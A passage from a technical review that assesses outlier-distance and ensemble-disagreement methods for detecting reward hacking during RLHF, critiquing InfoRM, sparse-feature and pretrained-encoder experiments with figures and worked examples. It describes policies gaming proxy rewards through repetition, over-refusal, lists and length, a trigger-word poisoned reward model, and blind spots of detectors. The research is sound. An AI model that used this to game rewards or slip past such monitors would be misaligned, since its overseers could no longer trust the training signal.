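The paper also derives its distance from a confidence region for a linear reward, similar to the one behind AdvPO. Like Zhu and colleagues, but unlike Zhang and colleagues, it starts from the matrix of differences between paired responses. It then expands each product of differences and drops the cross terms, which leaves about twice the matrix for the supervised model's responses. Dropping them assumes that the two responses in a pair are independent and that the average vector is zero.

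Two answers to the same prompt usually share a topic and a language, so their vectors are probably not independent. If the vectors have correlation ρ along some direction with variance v, their difference has variance 2v(1 − ρ) along it, not 2v. At ρ = 0.9, the 2v approximation overstates the coverage of that direction tenfold. In the earlier example of French and English answers, ρ is 1, so the labels contain no information about the direction.

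Compression could help here. Information that both answers share does little to predict which one is preferred, and the bottleneck penalizes encoding it, so a well-trained encoder should mostly drop it and bring ρ close to zero. An experimenter could measure ρ directly in both kinds of feature space.

Another weakness of the derivation is that it assumes the supervised fine-tuned model generated the responses in the preference data. In the experiments, that model was fine-tuned on ShareGPT conversations, but the preference data was Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness sets, whose responses came from other models.

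### What the experiments found

The 2025 experiments cover four models (Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B) and prompts from fifteen datasets. GPT-4 marked which of each optimized policy's responses were hacked. The researchers plotted the Mahalanobis distances of the supervised model's responses, the policy's normal responses and its hacked ones. For every combination of model and dataset, they report that normal responses stayed close to the reference set and hacked ones were much farther out. In the 2024 paper, Miao and colleagues found similar outliers on sixteen datasets, and the outliers persisted when they varied the number of dimensions and β.

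Both indices also rise sharply during training. In a run against a standard reward model, the Cluster Separation Index rose abruptly between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. The Mahalanobis index stayed low at first and then climbed steeply, and in the same experiments GPT-4's preference for the optimized policy over the supervised model declined late in training. Using the Mahalanobis index to decide when to stop produced a better Llama2-7B policy than training to the end or adding a KL penalty. This at least connects the index to a separate measure of quality, although stopping at a fixed earlier step might have worked as well.

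Results from using the distance as a penalty are more informative. One policy was trained with γD subtracted from each response's reward and another with a KL penalty, both with InfoRM as the proxy. On Llama2-7B, GPT-4 preferred the distance-penalized policy by 57% to 13% on helpfulness prompts and by 30% to 24% on harmlessness prompts. Both penalties hold the policy near its starting point, so closeness alone doesn't easily explain the difference. Against InfoRM with no penalty, the distance-penalized policy won 39% to 16% on harmlessness prompts, where some hacking remained, but only 28% to 24% on helpfulness prompts.

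#### Mahalanobis, Euclidean and cosine distance

On Llama2-7B with AlpacaFarm prompts, the researchers compared three distances in the compressed space. Only the Mahalanobis distance clearly separated the hacked responses. The groups overlapped heavily under Euclidean distance, and nearly all responses clustered tightly near zero under cosine distance. The comparison covers one model and one dataset, but it raises doubt about the 2024 index, which relies on Euclidean distance. However, that index measures distance to the nearest reference response, which may work better than distance from the mean.

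The difference between Mahalanobis and Euclidean distance also raises a doubt about why the method works. Training pulls the vectors toward a standard Gaussian, for which the two distances are the same. Since they behave so differently, the reference vectors must vary far more in some directions than in others. The encoder discards information by letting a dimension's mean stay nearly constant across responses, and the Mahalanobis distance then magnifies whatever variation is left.

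Suppose a useful dimension has a standard deviation of 1 and a suppressed one has 0.01. A shift of 0.05 along the suppressed dimension counts as five standard deviations, more than a shift of 4 along the useful one. Hacked responses might therefore stand out because of information that the bottleneck almost removed, rather than the preference information it kept. This applies if the distances use the encoder's mean, since sampling noise would hide such small shifts. Recomputing the distances without the low-variance directions would show whether those directions make hacked responses stand out.

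### Hacking labels are not gold-reward error

The labelling prompt gives GPT-4 a query and a response and asks it to label the response as hacking if it shows any of three signs: severe repetition, refusing a harmless request out of excessive caution, or straying far from the question. One labelled example answers a question about odd Christmas traditions and then ends with a long string of good wishes. Another explains which soil suits a cactus and then moves on to taking succulents outdoors.

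These responses are clearly bad, but GPT-4 never sees the proxy reward, so it can't judge whether the proxy overrated them. It would label a repetitive answer as hacked even if the proxy had correctly scored it low, and a fluent falsehood as normal even if the proxy had scored it high and the gold-reward error was large. The criteria also favour the method, since repetitive and rambling texts look unusual in almost any feature space, partly because they are long. The researchers cite earlier work showing that GPT-4 agrees with human judges, but even if they agreed about hacking, the label would not measure reward error.

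The 2024 paper did have a gold reward model, a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna model used in its simulated experiments. This model labelled responses to 20,000 AlpacaFarm instructions, in one version with 25% of the labels flipped. Miao and colleagues trained proxy reward models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters on these labels, then optimized a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia policy against them with PPO. With a standard 1.4-billion-parameter proxy, the gold score eventually fell while the proxy score kept rising, whereas both scores kept rising with InfoRM.

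That is good evidence that the bottleneck makes a better reward model. However, the paper reports the Cluster Separation Index only for runs on human preference data, which had no gold scores. The 2025 paper also has no gold scores, and says so. So neither paper shows that distance in the compressed space predicts gold-reward error, although the simulated runs produced all the data needed to check.

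### Does the space have to be compressed?

The claim that ordinary reward-model features don't work rests on one visual comparison in each paper. The researchers plotted the responses with t-SNE, a method designed to place high-dimensional vectors on a plane while keeping close neighbours together. The outliers in InfoRM's space were hacked responses, but in the standard reward model's space the points were more dispersed and some groups of outliers were not hacked.

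A t-SNE plot is a poor basis for this conclusion, because the gaps between groups need not reflect distances in the original space. The comparison includes no Mahalanobis distances for the standard model's features and no rates of missed detections or false alarms. If the policy was optimized against a standard reward model, as in the main 2024 plots of hacked responses, the comparison also changes two things at once. The standard features would come from the proxy used to optimize the policy, while InfoRM would be a second reward model that the policy was never optimized against. A second standard reward model, trained separately on the same data, would show how much of the advantage comes from that independence. Reducing its vectors to 128 dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variance, would test whether any compression would work as well.

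The contrary result, correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 for ordinary last-layer features, comes from a test that differs in almost every respect:

| | Zhang and colleagues | *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, standard model |
|---|---|---|
| Reference set | Preference training data | Supervised model's responses |
| Distance | Uncentred Mahalanobis score | Position on a t-SNE plot |
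| Sign of a bad reward | Gap between proxy and gold reward | GPT-4's hacking label |
| Unit | Probably averages over training steps | Single responses |

The difference in unit, training steps versus individual responses, could by itself explain why the results disagree. Suppose that in ordinary features, hacked and normal responses both lie at an average distance of 10 early in training and 14 late in training. The average distance would then rise with the average error and correlate with it almost perfectly across steps, but it wouldn't help separate hacked responses from normal ones at any given step.

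The choice of distance metric could matter as much as the choice of features. Euclidean distance failed even in the compressed space, so the standard features should be tested with Mahalanobis distance before being ruled out. The choice of reference set also changes what the distance measures. Distance from the preference data indicates where the reward model lacked labels, while distance from the supervised model's responses indicates how far the policy has moved. The hacking labels cover only three kinds of failure, so the standard features could track reward error well even if they match those labels poorly.

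The simplest way to test whether compression helps is to train a standard proxy and an InfoRM proxy on the same gold labels, optimize one policy against each, and score all the responses in both feature spaces with the same distance measure and reference set. If compression helps, the InfoRM space should predict gold-reward error better in both runs and among responses from the same checkpoint.

### Sparse features

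A sparse autoencoder also transforms a reward model's activations, but expands them. It turns each hidden state into a much longer vector of mostly zeros and learns to reconstruct the original from that vector. Researchers hope each entry will respond to one recognizable property of the text, but the training objective does not involve preferences.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) applies the idea to four reward models, with 16,384 sparse features from layer 12. The researchers took pairs that a model ranked correctly and altered them without changing which answer was better. In some, GPT-4o paraphrased the words with the most influence on the reward. In others, the researchers appended a warning to the better answer and praise to the worse one. For a deliberately poisoned model, they also inserted its trigger word in the prompt. They kept the alterations that flipped the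 model's preference and trained a small classifier to tell flipped pairs from the originals. Its accuracy on the poisoned model, with Anthropic's harmlessness data, was:

| Features | Paraphrase | Appended phrases | Trigger word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 51.4% | 73.6% | 54.3% |
| Principal components | 48.6% | 71.1% | 34.5% |
| Sparse features | 92.7% | 98.2% | 92.7% |

(The 34.5% is strange for a two-way choice. It could arise if the two versions of a pair landed on opposite sides of the random split, so that the classifier recognized the version it had seen in training and repeated its label.)

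The sparse features did far better even though the autoencoder was not trained to keep preference information and discard the rest. Separating the properties of a text may therefore matter more than compressing them. But part of the gain may come from the order of operations. The autoencoder applies its threshold to every token before averaging over the response, so a property that appears in only one word still leaves a trace, while the baselines average the hidden states first. Random features with the same threshold would be a useful control.

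The classifier also partly learned the style of the alterations. On one of the other models, its accuracy on paraphrases fell from 94.6% to 72.5% when Claude rather than GPT-4o wrote them, although accuracy with hidden states was only 53.5%.

Suppressing features gives more direct evidence about what drives the reward. When the alteration was a trigger word, suppressing the 200 features it raised most restored the correct preference in 95.1% of flipped pairs, compared with 14.1% for 200 random features. For paraphrases, the figures were 35.4% and 34.8%, so suppressing the chosen features worked about as well as suppressing random ones. Paraphrases are probably the closest of the three alterations to the gradual changes that policy optimization produces.

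When a proxy flips a preference by ranking the worse answer higher, its error on that answer must exceed its error on the better one. The flip doesn't show which answer the proxy misjudged or by how much, and it doesn't measure the error on a single response. The classifier also needs examples of failures to train on, whereas an outlier score needs only a reference set. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* involves no policy optimization and leaves monitoring these features during RLHF to future work, so nobody has yet compared distances in the sparse space with gold-reward error along an optimization trajectory.

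## The case for features from a pretrained encoder

Compression can discard information that affects the gold reward, and ordinary preference training may do the same, because it trains the network only to separate chosen responses from rejected ones. If a property hardly varied in the preference data, this training does little to make the network represent it. A policy could then change that property of its responses and lower their gold reward without changing their reward-model features. A language model without preference training might still represent the change, because it was trained to predict all kinds of text.

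### Feature collapse

A network can give unfamiliar inputs the same features as familiar ones, a problem that van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) call feature collapse in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*. If the collapse is complete, no distance computed from those features can separate the two groups.

They illustrate this with a toy problem. Each input is a pair of numbers, x₁ and x₂, both drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the label is the sign of x₁, apart from occasional noise. The best classifier ignores x₂, so its features for (1, 1000) can be identical to those for (1, 0). Whether that is a fault depends on what x₂ stands for. If x₂ is a medical measurement, an extreme value should raise an alarm, but if it is the temperature on a distant planet, the classifier is right to ignore it.

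van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, measured the effect on images. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and checked whether the networks' uncertainty was higher on photographs of house numbers. They report AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With an unconstrained network, one method got 0.498 and another 0.876. With a network constrained to roughly preserve distances between inputs, both got about 0.96. The unconstrained networks still classified almost 94% of familiar images correctly, so accuracy gave little hint of the problem. (The two kinds of network also had different architectures, which may explain part of the gap.)

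This result doesn't carry over directly to reward models, because the training objective is different. The methods in the 2021 paper minimize a term that gets smaller as feature vectors line up, so training actively pushes the vectors together. The Bradley-Terry loss has no such term. Its gradient with respect to the chosen response's feature vector is

∂loss/∂e_c = −(1 − p) φ

where p is the probability that the reward model gives to the annotator's choice and φ is the weight vector of the head. The loss therefore pushes the vector along φ and in no other direction. Other directions change only as a side effect, because all responses share the network's weights. Preference training can flatten them, but nothing in the loss requires it. InfoRM's bottleneck does reward discarding information, so the worry about collapse applies more strongly to compressed features than to ordinary ones.

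### A two-coordinate example

Suppose each response is described by two numbers, u for how detailed it is and v for how much of the detail is invented. In the preference data, u has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and v is always 0. The gold reward is u − v. The effect of v can't be learned from the labels, so the proxy reward is just u, and the gold-reward error is exactly v. Suppose also that fine-tuning drops v from the features.

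Because v never varies in the reference set, the covariance matrix of the pretrained features needs regularization. Adding a constant of 0.01 to every variance gives v a standard deviation of 0.1 and barely affects u. Two responses from an optimized policy then compare as follows:

| Response (u, v) | Proxy reward | Gold reward | Error | Reward-model distance | Pretrained distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
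| Detailed and accurate (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Detailed and partly invented (2, 3) | 2 | −1 | 3 | 2 | 30 |

The reward-model distance is the same for both responses, although only one has a wrong reward. The pretrained distance separates them easily.

The proxy never rewards v itself, so apart from random drift, the policy moves along v only if v is linked to something the proxy does reward. Here, the proxy rewards details, and inventing them is an easy way to produce more. The argument for pretrained features relies on such a link, so it is weaker for properties without one.

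Now suppose v measures topic, such as the amount of cooking advice in a response, and the gold reward depends only on u, with the gold reward equal to u. The proxy rewards and distances in the table stay the same, but both errors are now 0. The pretrained distance of 30 is a false positive, while the reward-model distance is correctly unaffected by the change of topic. The features are identical in both versions of the example, so we can tell which version applies only from the gold reward.

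### How much preference training flattens

The closest evidence from language reward models comes from Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*. They took the Llama and Qwen versions of Skywork-Reward-V2, an open reward model originally trained on 26 million preference pairs, and fine-tuned each on 1,000 more pairs from a single domain. In the harmful runs, the chosen response gave bad medical or financial advice. In a control run, both responses gave sound medical advice, and the chosen one was more polite.

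They then measured the angle between the features of sound and harmful answers to the same questions, using 799 new pairs. At the last token of the Llama version, the angle fell from 27.6° to between 3.5° and 4.0° in both the control and harmful runs. When they averaged the features over all tokens, it fell by at most 8.5°. Brief training on politeness therefore reduced the difference between sound and harmful advice, most strongly in the last-token features that reward-model outlier scores normally use.

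But flattened information may still be usable. The control model gave the sound answer the higher reward in about 90% of pairs, down from 100%, with only 4° between the vectors. Mahalanobis distance also adjusts for scale, so it doesn't change if fine-tuning shrinks a direction a hundredfold for every response.

Regularization can undo this protection. In the example, the added constant supplied all of the spread along v. If fine-tuning shrank v a hundredfold instead of dropping it, the invented details would move from v = 3 to v = 0.03, or from 30 standard deviations to 0.3. If reward-model features miss some kind of drift, an experimenter should therefore try a smaller constant before concluding that the information is gone.

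The original, much broader preference training seems to have had the opposite effect. Puri and Prakash report an angle of 19.0° for the instruction-tuned Llama model that the reward model was built on, and 27.6° for the reward model itself. For Qwen, the angles are 18.9° and 31.3°. Preference data usually covers harmful advice, so these results fit the claim that training keeps what separates chosen from rejected responses. They don't test whether training loses properties that the data never covered.

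Two studies of reward accuracy suggest that reward training can degrade useful pretrained features. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) attributes this to the reward head, which starts with random weights and can distort the features early in training. It counters the distortion by also training the same hidden states to generate text. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) trained strong models on preference labels from weaker ones and found that penalizing drift from the pretrained representation improved accuracy on other preference datasets. Neither result shows that preserving pretrained features would also improve outlier scores.

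*CoRe* (2026) provides a clear counterexample from video generation. The features entering the reward head separated real videos from generated ones almost perfectly, with only 1.3% of a sample's nearest neighbours coming from the other group. The generated videos lay beyond the high-reward end of the real ones. A reward model's features can therefore reveal drift very well, at least when the drift is large and raises the reward.

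### Detecting unfamiliar text

Most of the experimental support for pretrained features comes from text classification. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, took RoBERTa, a pretrained text encoder, and used it either as it was or after ten epochs of fine-tuning on a labelled dataset. They computed each text's Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean and tested whether it separated that dataset from unfamiliar texts. These are some of the AUROC values, with the standard classification loss for the fine-tuned model:

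| Familiar texts | Unfamiliar texts | Pretrained | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Sentence pairs from an inference test (RTE) | 1.000 | 0.945 |
| Newsgroup posts | Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.990 | 0.961 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | Film-review sentences (SST-2) | 0.996 | 0.893 |
| News in some categories | News in other categories | 0.550 | 0.877 |

With the threshold set to accept 95% of the newsgroup posts, the best fine-tuned model also accepted 24.8% of the RTE texts, while the pretrained model accepted none.

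Uppaal and colleagues explain that the pretrained model places a whole dataset in one tight cluster, so unfamiliar texts fall outside it. Fine-tuning splits that cluster into one per class, and unfamiliar texts land in the gaps. More fine-tuning made detection worse. With one training method, the AUROC for RTE fell from 0.955 after one epoch to 0.919 after ten. But when all the texts came from the same news source, familiar and unfamiliar ones overlapped in the pretrained space, and fine-tuning separated them.

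The news result is probably the best guide to the early part of an optimization trajectory. The policy keeps answering the same kinds of prompts, and its first changes are likely to be subtler than the difference between a newsgroup post and a film review. Late in a run, when responses may have degenerated into repetition, the other rows could be more relevant. Pretrained features might therefore give a reliable warning only after the responses have obviously degraded.

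The distance formula also matters. On the news data, the same pretrained features reached 0.816 when Uppaal and colleagues used the distance to a near neighbour instead of the Mahalanobis distance. Fine-tuned features still did better, at 0.925, but the gap was much smaller.

*Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* favours fine-tuning. One of its tests used CLINC150, which contains requests to a dialogue assistant labelled with 150 intents, plus requests that match none of them. RoBERTa fine-tuned on the intents reached an AUROC of 0.984. To find out why, the researchers split the distance into contributions from directions ordered by variance. After fine-tuning, unfamiliar requests stood out in the directions beyond the first 150, where familiar requests varied very little. The researchers saw no such pattern without fine-tuning.

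The unfamiliar requests landed away from the familiar ones, whereas feature collapse would have put them on top of each other. However, a reward model learns a single score rather than 150 classes, so its training may not organize the feature space the same way.

Newer pretrained models have narrowed the gap. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, used one mean and one covariance matrix for all familiar texts, with no class labels. An experimenter would score responses the same way, so their results are more relevant than those based on class means. On CLINC150, frozen BERT, an older encoder, reached 0.791, while the language models Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B reached 0.856 and 0.903. They compare these results with 0.821 from *Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection via Pre-trained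 Transformers* (2021), which fine-tuned BERT without intent labels.

Larger models didn't always do better. With film-review sentences as the familiar texts and texts from other sources as the unfamiliar ones, Qwen3-4B scored 0.951, below both frozen BERT (0.965) and fine-tuned BERT (0.981). Even on CLINC150, Qwen3-4B scored 0.903, well below the 0.984 of a much smaller model fine-tuned on intent labels.

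### Relative Mahalanobis distance

The main objection to pretrained features is that most of what they encode has nothing to do with reward. Under Euclidean distance, a few high-variance directions, which in text probably reflect things like topic and style, can dominate the distance. Mahalanobis distance avoids that, but it gives thousands of irrelevant directions the same weight as the relevant ones. If the features have 2,048 dimensions and are Gaussian, the squared distance of an ordinary response averages 2,048 with a standard deviation of 64. A deviation of five standard deviations in a single direction contributes only 25 to a response's squared distance, so it is easy to miss.

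Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, found this problem in image features. When they compared two similar image datasets, the unfamiliar images stood out in the 120 directions of highest variance. In all the other directions, the two groups had similar distances, and the sum of those contributions swamped the difference. Their remedy is the relative Mahalanobis distance:

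relative distance = min over k of ( D_k² − D_0² )

Here D_k is the distance to the mean of class k, using a covariance matrix shared by all classes. D_0 is the distance to a background Gaussian fitted to all the training data, ignoring class. A direction in which the classes look like the background contributes about equally to both terms, so the contributions roughly cancel.

For pretrained BERT on CLINC150, this raised the AUROC from 75.5% to 92.0%. For BERT fine-tuned on the intents, it made almost no difference (97.9% before and 97.6% after). The researchers suggest that fine-tuning had already removed the features that don't help tell inputs apart. If so, the same loss of information that makes reward-model features look risky also makes plain Mahalanobis distance work well after fine-tuning.

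*A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) found a similar pattern across many image models, with the relative distance helping most when a model had not been fine-tuned on the familiar dataset. The useful directions also differed between models. In one pretrained model, detection worked best with the low-variance directions, the opposite of the earlier result. An experimenter therefore can't assume that any fixed set of directions is safe to discard.

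Preference data has no classes, and treating it all as one class makes the two Gaussians identical, so every response scores zero. Ren and colleagues' 2022 paper on text generators solved this by fitting the background Gaussian to a separate, broad collection of web text. They tested whether the features of a summarization model trained on BBC articles could identify articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The relative distance raised the AUROC from 0.651 to 0.828. For a reward model, the reference Gaussian could be fitted to the preference data and the background Gaussian to responses to a much wider range of prompts.

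This only partly answers the objection, because the subtraction removes only directions in which the reference set and the background are alike. In the cooking example, suppose v has a standard deviation of 3 in the background. The response at (2, 3) then has a squared distance of about 904 from the reference set and 5 from the background, so its relative distance is 899 and the false alarm remains. If the preference data had covered cooking as widely as the background does, the subtraction would have cancelled out the topic.

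The subtraction can also hide real failures. If neither the preference data nor the background contains endlessly repetitive text, a repetitive response is far from both, and the two distances may cancel. The 2022 paper reduces this risk for summaries by fitting the background to the model's own outputs on web pages, including bad outputs. An experimenter could similarly fit the background to the policy's responses to unusual prompts.

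### Evidence on reward error

No published study appears to have compared pretrained features with reward-model features as predictors of gold-reward error. The nearest comparisons, by Miao and colleagues and Yu and colleagues, do not include pretrained features. The evidence for pretrained features comes from a different task, detecting unfamiliar inputs. As the cooking example shows, a score can detect unfamiliar inputs perfectly while the reward error stays at zero. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) studies unfamiliar inputs to reward models, but it uses an energy score, which is computed from a network's outputs rather than from distances between features.

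*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) compares the policy's hidden states for eight overoptimized responses and eight normal ones, and shows clear differences in how similar those states are. This is only suggestive, because sixteen examples can't establish a correlation with reward error, and a policy trained against a reward model isn't a pretrained encoder in the sense used here.

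The human ratings in the 2022 paper by Ren and colleagues are a reason for caution. Crowd workers rated the model's summaries of articles and conversations from four datasets, one of them familiar. Across all four, more distant summaries were rated worse, with a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.385 between the summary's relative distance and its quality. Within the familiar dataset, the correlation was only 0.053. The features came from a fine-tuned summarizer, so the result is little evidence about which features are best. But it shows that a score can separate datasets very well and still be almost useless for ranking the quality of familiar-looking text. Responses along an optimization trajectory probably fall between these two cases.

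## The case that distance does not measure reward error

The arguments for reward-model, compressed and pretrained features all assume that a proxy tends to be wrong on unfamiliar responses, and differ only in how to measure unfamiliarity. Sceptics reject that assumption because a proxy can misjudge a response that looks just like its training data and correctly score a very unusual one. If most of the error is on responses that resemble the training data, outlier scores will not usefully predict it in any feature space.

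### Familiar mistakes and unfamiliar successes

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tested how many of an image classifier's mistakes a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would catch. They combined three familiar datasets with 27 unfamiliar ones, and could simulate a perfect detector because they knew where every image came from. When the unfamiliar images belonged to entirely new classes, the detector missed more than 7% of the mistakes in most tests, because the classifiers also made mistakes on familiar images. When the unfamiliar images were altered versions of familiar ones, it missed more mistakes and also raised many false alarms, since the classifiers often still got the altered images right. In one example, moderate brightening lowered accuracy only from 93.7% to 80.4%.

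Reward models probably make many more familiar mistakes than these classifiers, judging by the modest validation accuracy of Zhang and colleagues' proxies.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real detectors, and the ranking changed depending on whether they scored the detectors on catching unfamiliar images or on catching the model's mistakes. We therefore can't use the AUROC results for text encoders to determine which encoder would best predict reward error.

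*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) also shows that the best directions to measure depend on the unfamiliar dataset. When the researchers used the unfamiliar images to choose how many principal components to keep, the Mahalanobis AUROC rose by more than ten points on average. But the components that worked best for one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others. If reward models behave the same way, directions that predict the error in one optimization run may not predict it in the next.

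### Noise and extrapolation

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people optimize for it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several mechanisms, including regressional Goodhart, which comes from selecting for noise in the proxy, and extremal Goodhart, which comes from reaching a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. *Embedded Agency* (2019) relates the difference between these two to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. The two mechanisms are the noise and distribution-shift explanations that Gao and colleagues gave for the gap between proxy and gold reward.

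Only extrapolation gives an outlier score something to detect. Suppose gold reward and noise are independent and normal, with mean 0 and variance 1, and that neither depends on distance. Responses with a proxy reward of 2 then have an average error of 1, whether they are near or far. Individual errors vary around that average with a standard deviation of 0.71, and distance says nothing about which responses have the larger ones. (In reward-model features, distance can still correlate with the error through the proxy reward, which alone would predict it just as well.)

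The curves that Gao and colleagues fitted suggest when each mechanism matters. Proxy reward grew roughly in proportion to d, the square root of the KL divergence. If its slope is a, the gap between proxy and gold reward under best-of-n is

a·d − d(α − β·d) = (a − α)·d + β·d²

They attribute the first term to noise and most of the second to extrapolation. The first term is larger until d reaches (a − α)/β, so an outlier score should have little to detect early in optimization and more later. This is a rough guide, because a straight line did not fit the best-of-n proxy rewards well.

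The result that noise alone never makes gold reward fall also assumes that the noise is normal or tightly bounded. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the noise has a power-law tail thicker than the goal's, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the highest-scoring items.

Rare large errors can have a similar effect. Suppose gold rewards follow a standard normal distribution and the proxy is exact, except that it overrates a random one in every 1,000 responses by 10 points. The average gold reward of the best-of-n winner is then about 1.5 at n = 10, 2.3 at n = 100 and 1.4 at n = 1,000. The drop at n = 1,000 is overoptimization without extrapolation, and no outlier score will flag the overrated responses if they look ordinary. A fall in gold reward therefore doesn't prove that the responses have become unfamiliar.

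### Disagreement between reward models

The experiments closest to this question mostly use a different warning signal, disagreement between reward models. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label preference data and trained two 8-billion-parameter proxies on it with different random seeds. After standardizing both rewards, they measured disagreement as

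R₁ − c·R₂

where R₁ is the reward from the proxy under attack, R₂ is the reward from the other proxy and c is a constant, typically above 1.

On ordinary samples from the initial policy, disagreement had a Pearson correlation of −0.05 with the gold score. Bukharin and colleagues then used their method, Adv-RM, to train a policy to maximize disagreement while keeping R₁ above the initial policy's average for the prompt. On this policy's responses, the correlation was −0.70. R₁ was similar in the two sets, so a higher proxy reward doesn't explain the difference. They conclude that disagreement is a useful sign of low quality only when it is high.

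The −0.05 correlation does not show that uncertainty scores fail on ordinary responses. The experiment compared disagreement, rather than distance, with the gold score, and a measure can have almost no correlation with the gold score yet still predict error well. Suppose each proxy equals the gold reward plus its own independent noise, with equal variances, and c = 1. The gold reward cancels out of R₁ − R₂, so disagreement has zero correlation with the gold score but a correlation of 0.71 with the first proxy's error.

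The −0.70 also needs careful interpretation, because Adv-RM rewarded responses for getting a low R₂, the score from a second proxy trained on the gold model's labels. Low R₂ scores should therefore often coincide with low gold scores. Disagreement between the proxies includes this second estimate of quality, which an outlier score lacks.

Gleave and Irving (2022) had earlier measured error more directly in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. They trained one reward model on a full set of human comparisons between summaries and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth. They then trained ensembles on labels sampled from those probabilities. For each pair of summaries, they measured error as the KL divergence between the ensemble's prediction and the true probabilities. The rank correlation between this error and disagreement among the ensemble's members was at most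 0.36, so disagreement predicted error only weakly on ordinary data. Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model.

### Errors that every model shares

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested more varied ensembles. They pretrained five copies of the T5 language model with different random seeds and fine-tuned each copy five times on every task. The resulting reward models had almost the same accuracy on held-out data, but their scores differed more as RLHF changed the policy's responses. Ensembles built from different pretrained copies produced better policies than ensembles built from a single copy.

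Even the varied ensembles did not prevent reward hacking. About 8% of responses in the helpful-assistant data were formatted as lists, but after RLHF the share rose to roughly 50%. Summaries doubled in length in one task, and in another, which rewarded factual consistency, they became shorter and left out numbers. All members of the ensemble favoured these changes, so measuring their disagreement did not detect the reward hacking.

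In the example with two noisy proxies, the correlation between disagreement and error falls from 0.71 to 0.5 if half of each proxy's error variance comes from a mistake they share, and the proxies never disagree if they share the whole error.

Adding members to a reward-model ensemble doesn't remove a bias they share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) considers reward models drawn independently from one training process. Optimizing against the average of n such models gives a gold reward that approaches the one from optimizing against the process's mean reward, and the gap shrinks like 1/√n. If that mean is biased, the policy still exploits the bias, even with a large ensemble.

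Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show what the usual ways of penalizing uncertainty assume. They treat the reward for each response as a distribution and replace it with

r̃ = −λ log E[ e^(−r/λ) ]

where λ is the weight of the KL penalty. A very large λ gives the ensemble's mean, and a λ near zero gives its lowest score. For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the result is μ − σ²/(2λ). When members share an error, σ² stays small and the formula barely lowers the reward.

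Hahami and colleagues stress that the penalty helps only if σ² tracks the model's real uncertainty, but their paper has no experiments that test this. The same condition applies to the last-layer score, which has nearly the same form as a Bayesian variance. Their formula for the penalty's strength assumes that distance tracks uncertainty, so it is not evidence that distance does.

Eisenstein and colleagues' explanation for the shared errors supports using distance. They suggest that all ensemble members may extrapolate in the same wrong way far from the preference data, and they call for methods that explicitly represent how far responses have shifted. But distance might still miss the lists. About one in twelve responses in the preference data was a list, so a single list is not unusual, although a policy that writes lists half the time is.

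### Closer to the data, with more disagreement

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report a case where distance and disagreement moved in opposite directions. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy with direct preference optimization at three values of β, which controls how close the policy stays to its reference model. They then trained each version further against an ensemble of three small reward models, with correct answers to GSM8K problems as exact ground truth.

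The policies with higher β produced responses closer to the centre of the reward model's training data. Their average cosine distance from it, in one reward model's mean-pooled features, fell from about 0.175 at β = 0.310 to 0.163 at β = 2.379. The ensemble's disagreement, measured by standard deviation, rose with β from 1.80 to 2.03 and then 2.09. The rank correlations with β were −1.00 for distance and +1.00 for disagreement.

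With only three levels, these correlations are very weak evidence. Three values in random order will steadily rise or fall a third of the time, which is enough for a perfect rank correlation. The paper reports p < 0.05 for a similar correlation between β and reward hacking, but an exact two-sided test on three points can't give a p-value below 0.33.

The measurements are also hard to compare because the researchers measured distance before the second stage of training and apparently averaged disagreement during it. They used cosine distance, which failed to separate hacked responses even in InfoRM's compressed space.

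Their measure of hacking has a more serious problem. It divides proxy reward and accuracy by the size of their starting values, subtracts the scaled accuracy from the scaled reward and adds up the positive differences. In the run with the lowest β, the difference reached about −3 million. That would happen if the first batch contained no correct answers, because the formula would then divide by a tiny constant. The result therefore isn't good evidence that the policies nearest the data did the most hacking. It does suggest that proxy reward and accuracy can disagree even when a policy stays near the data, which should be tested with more levels of β and a better distance measure.

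### Where the warning has to work

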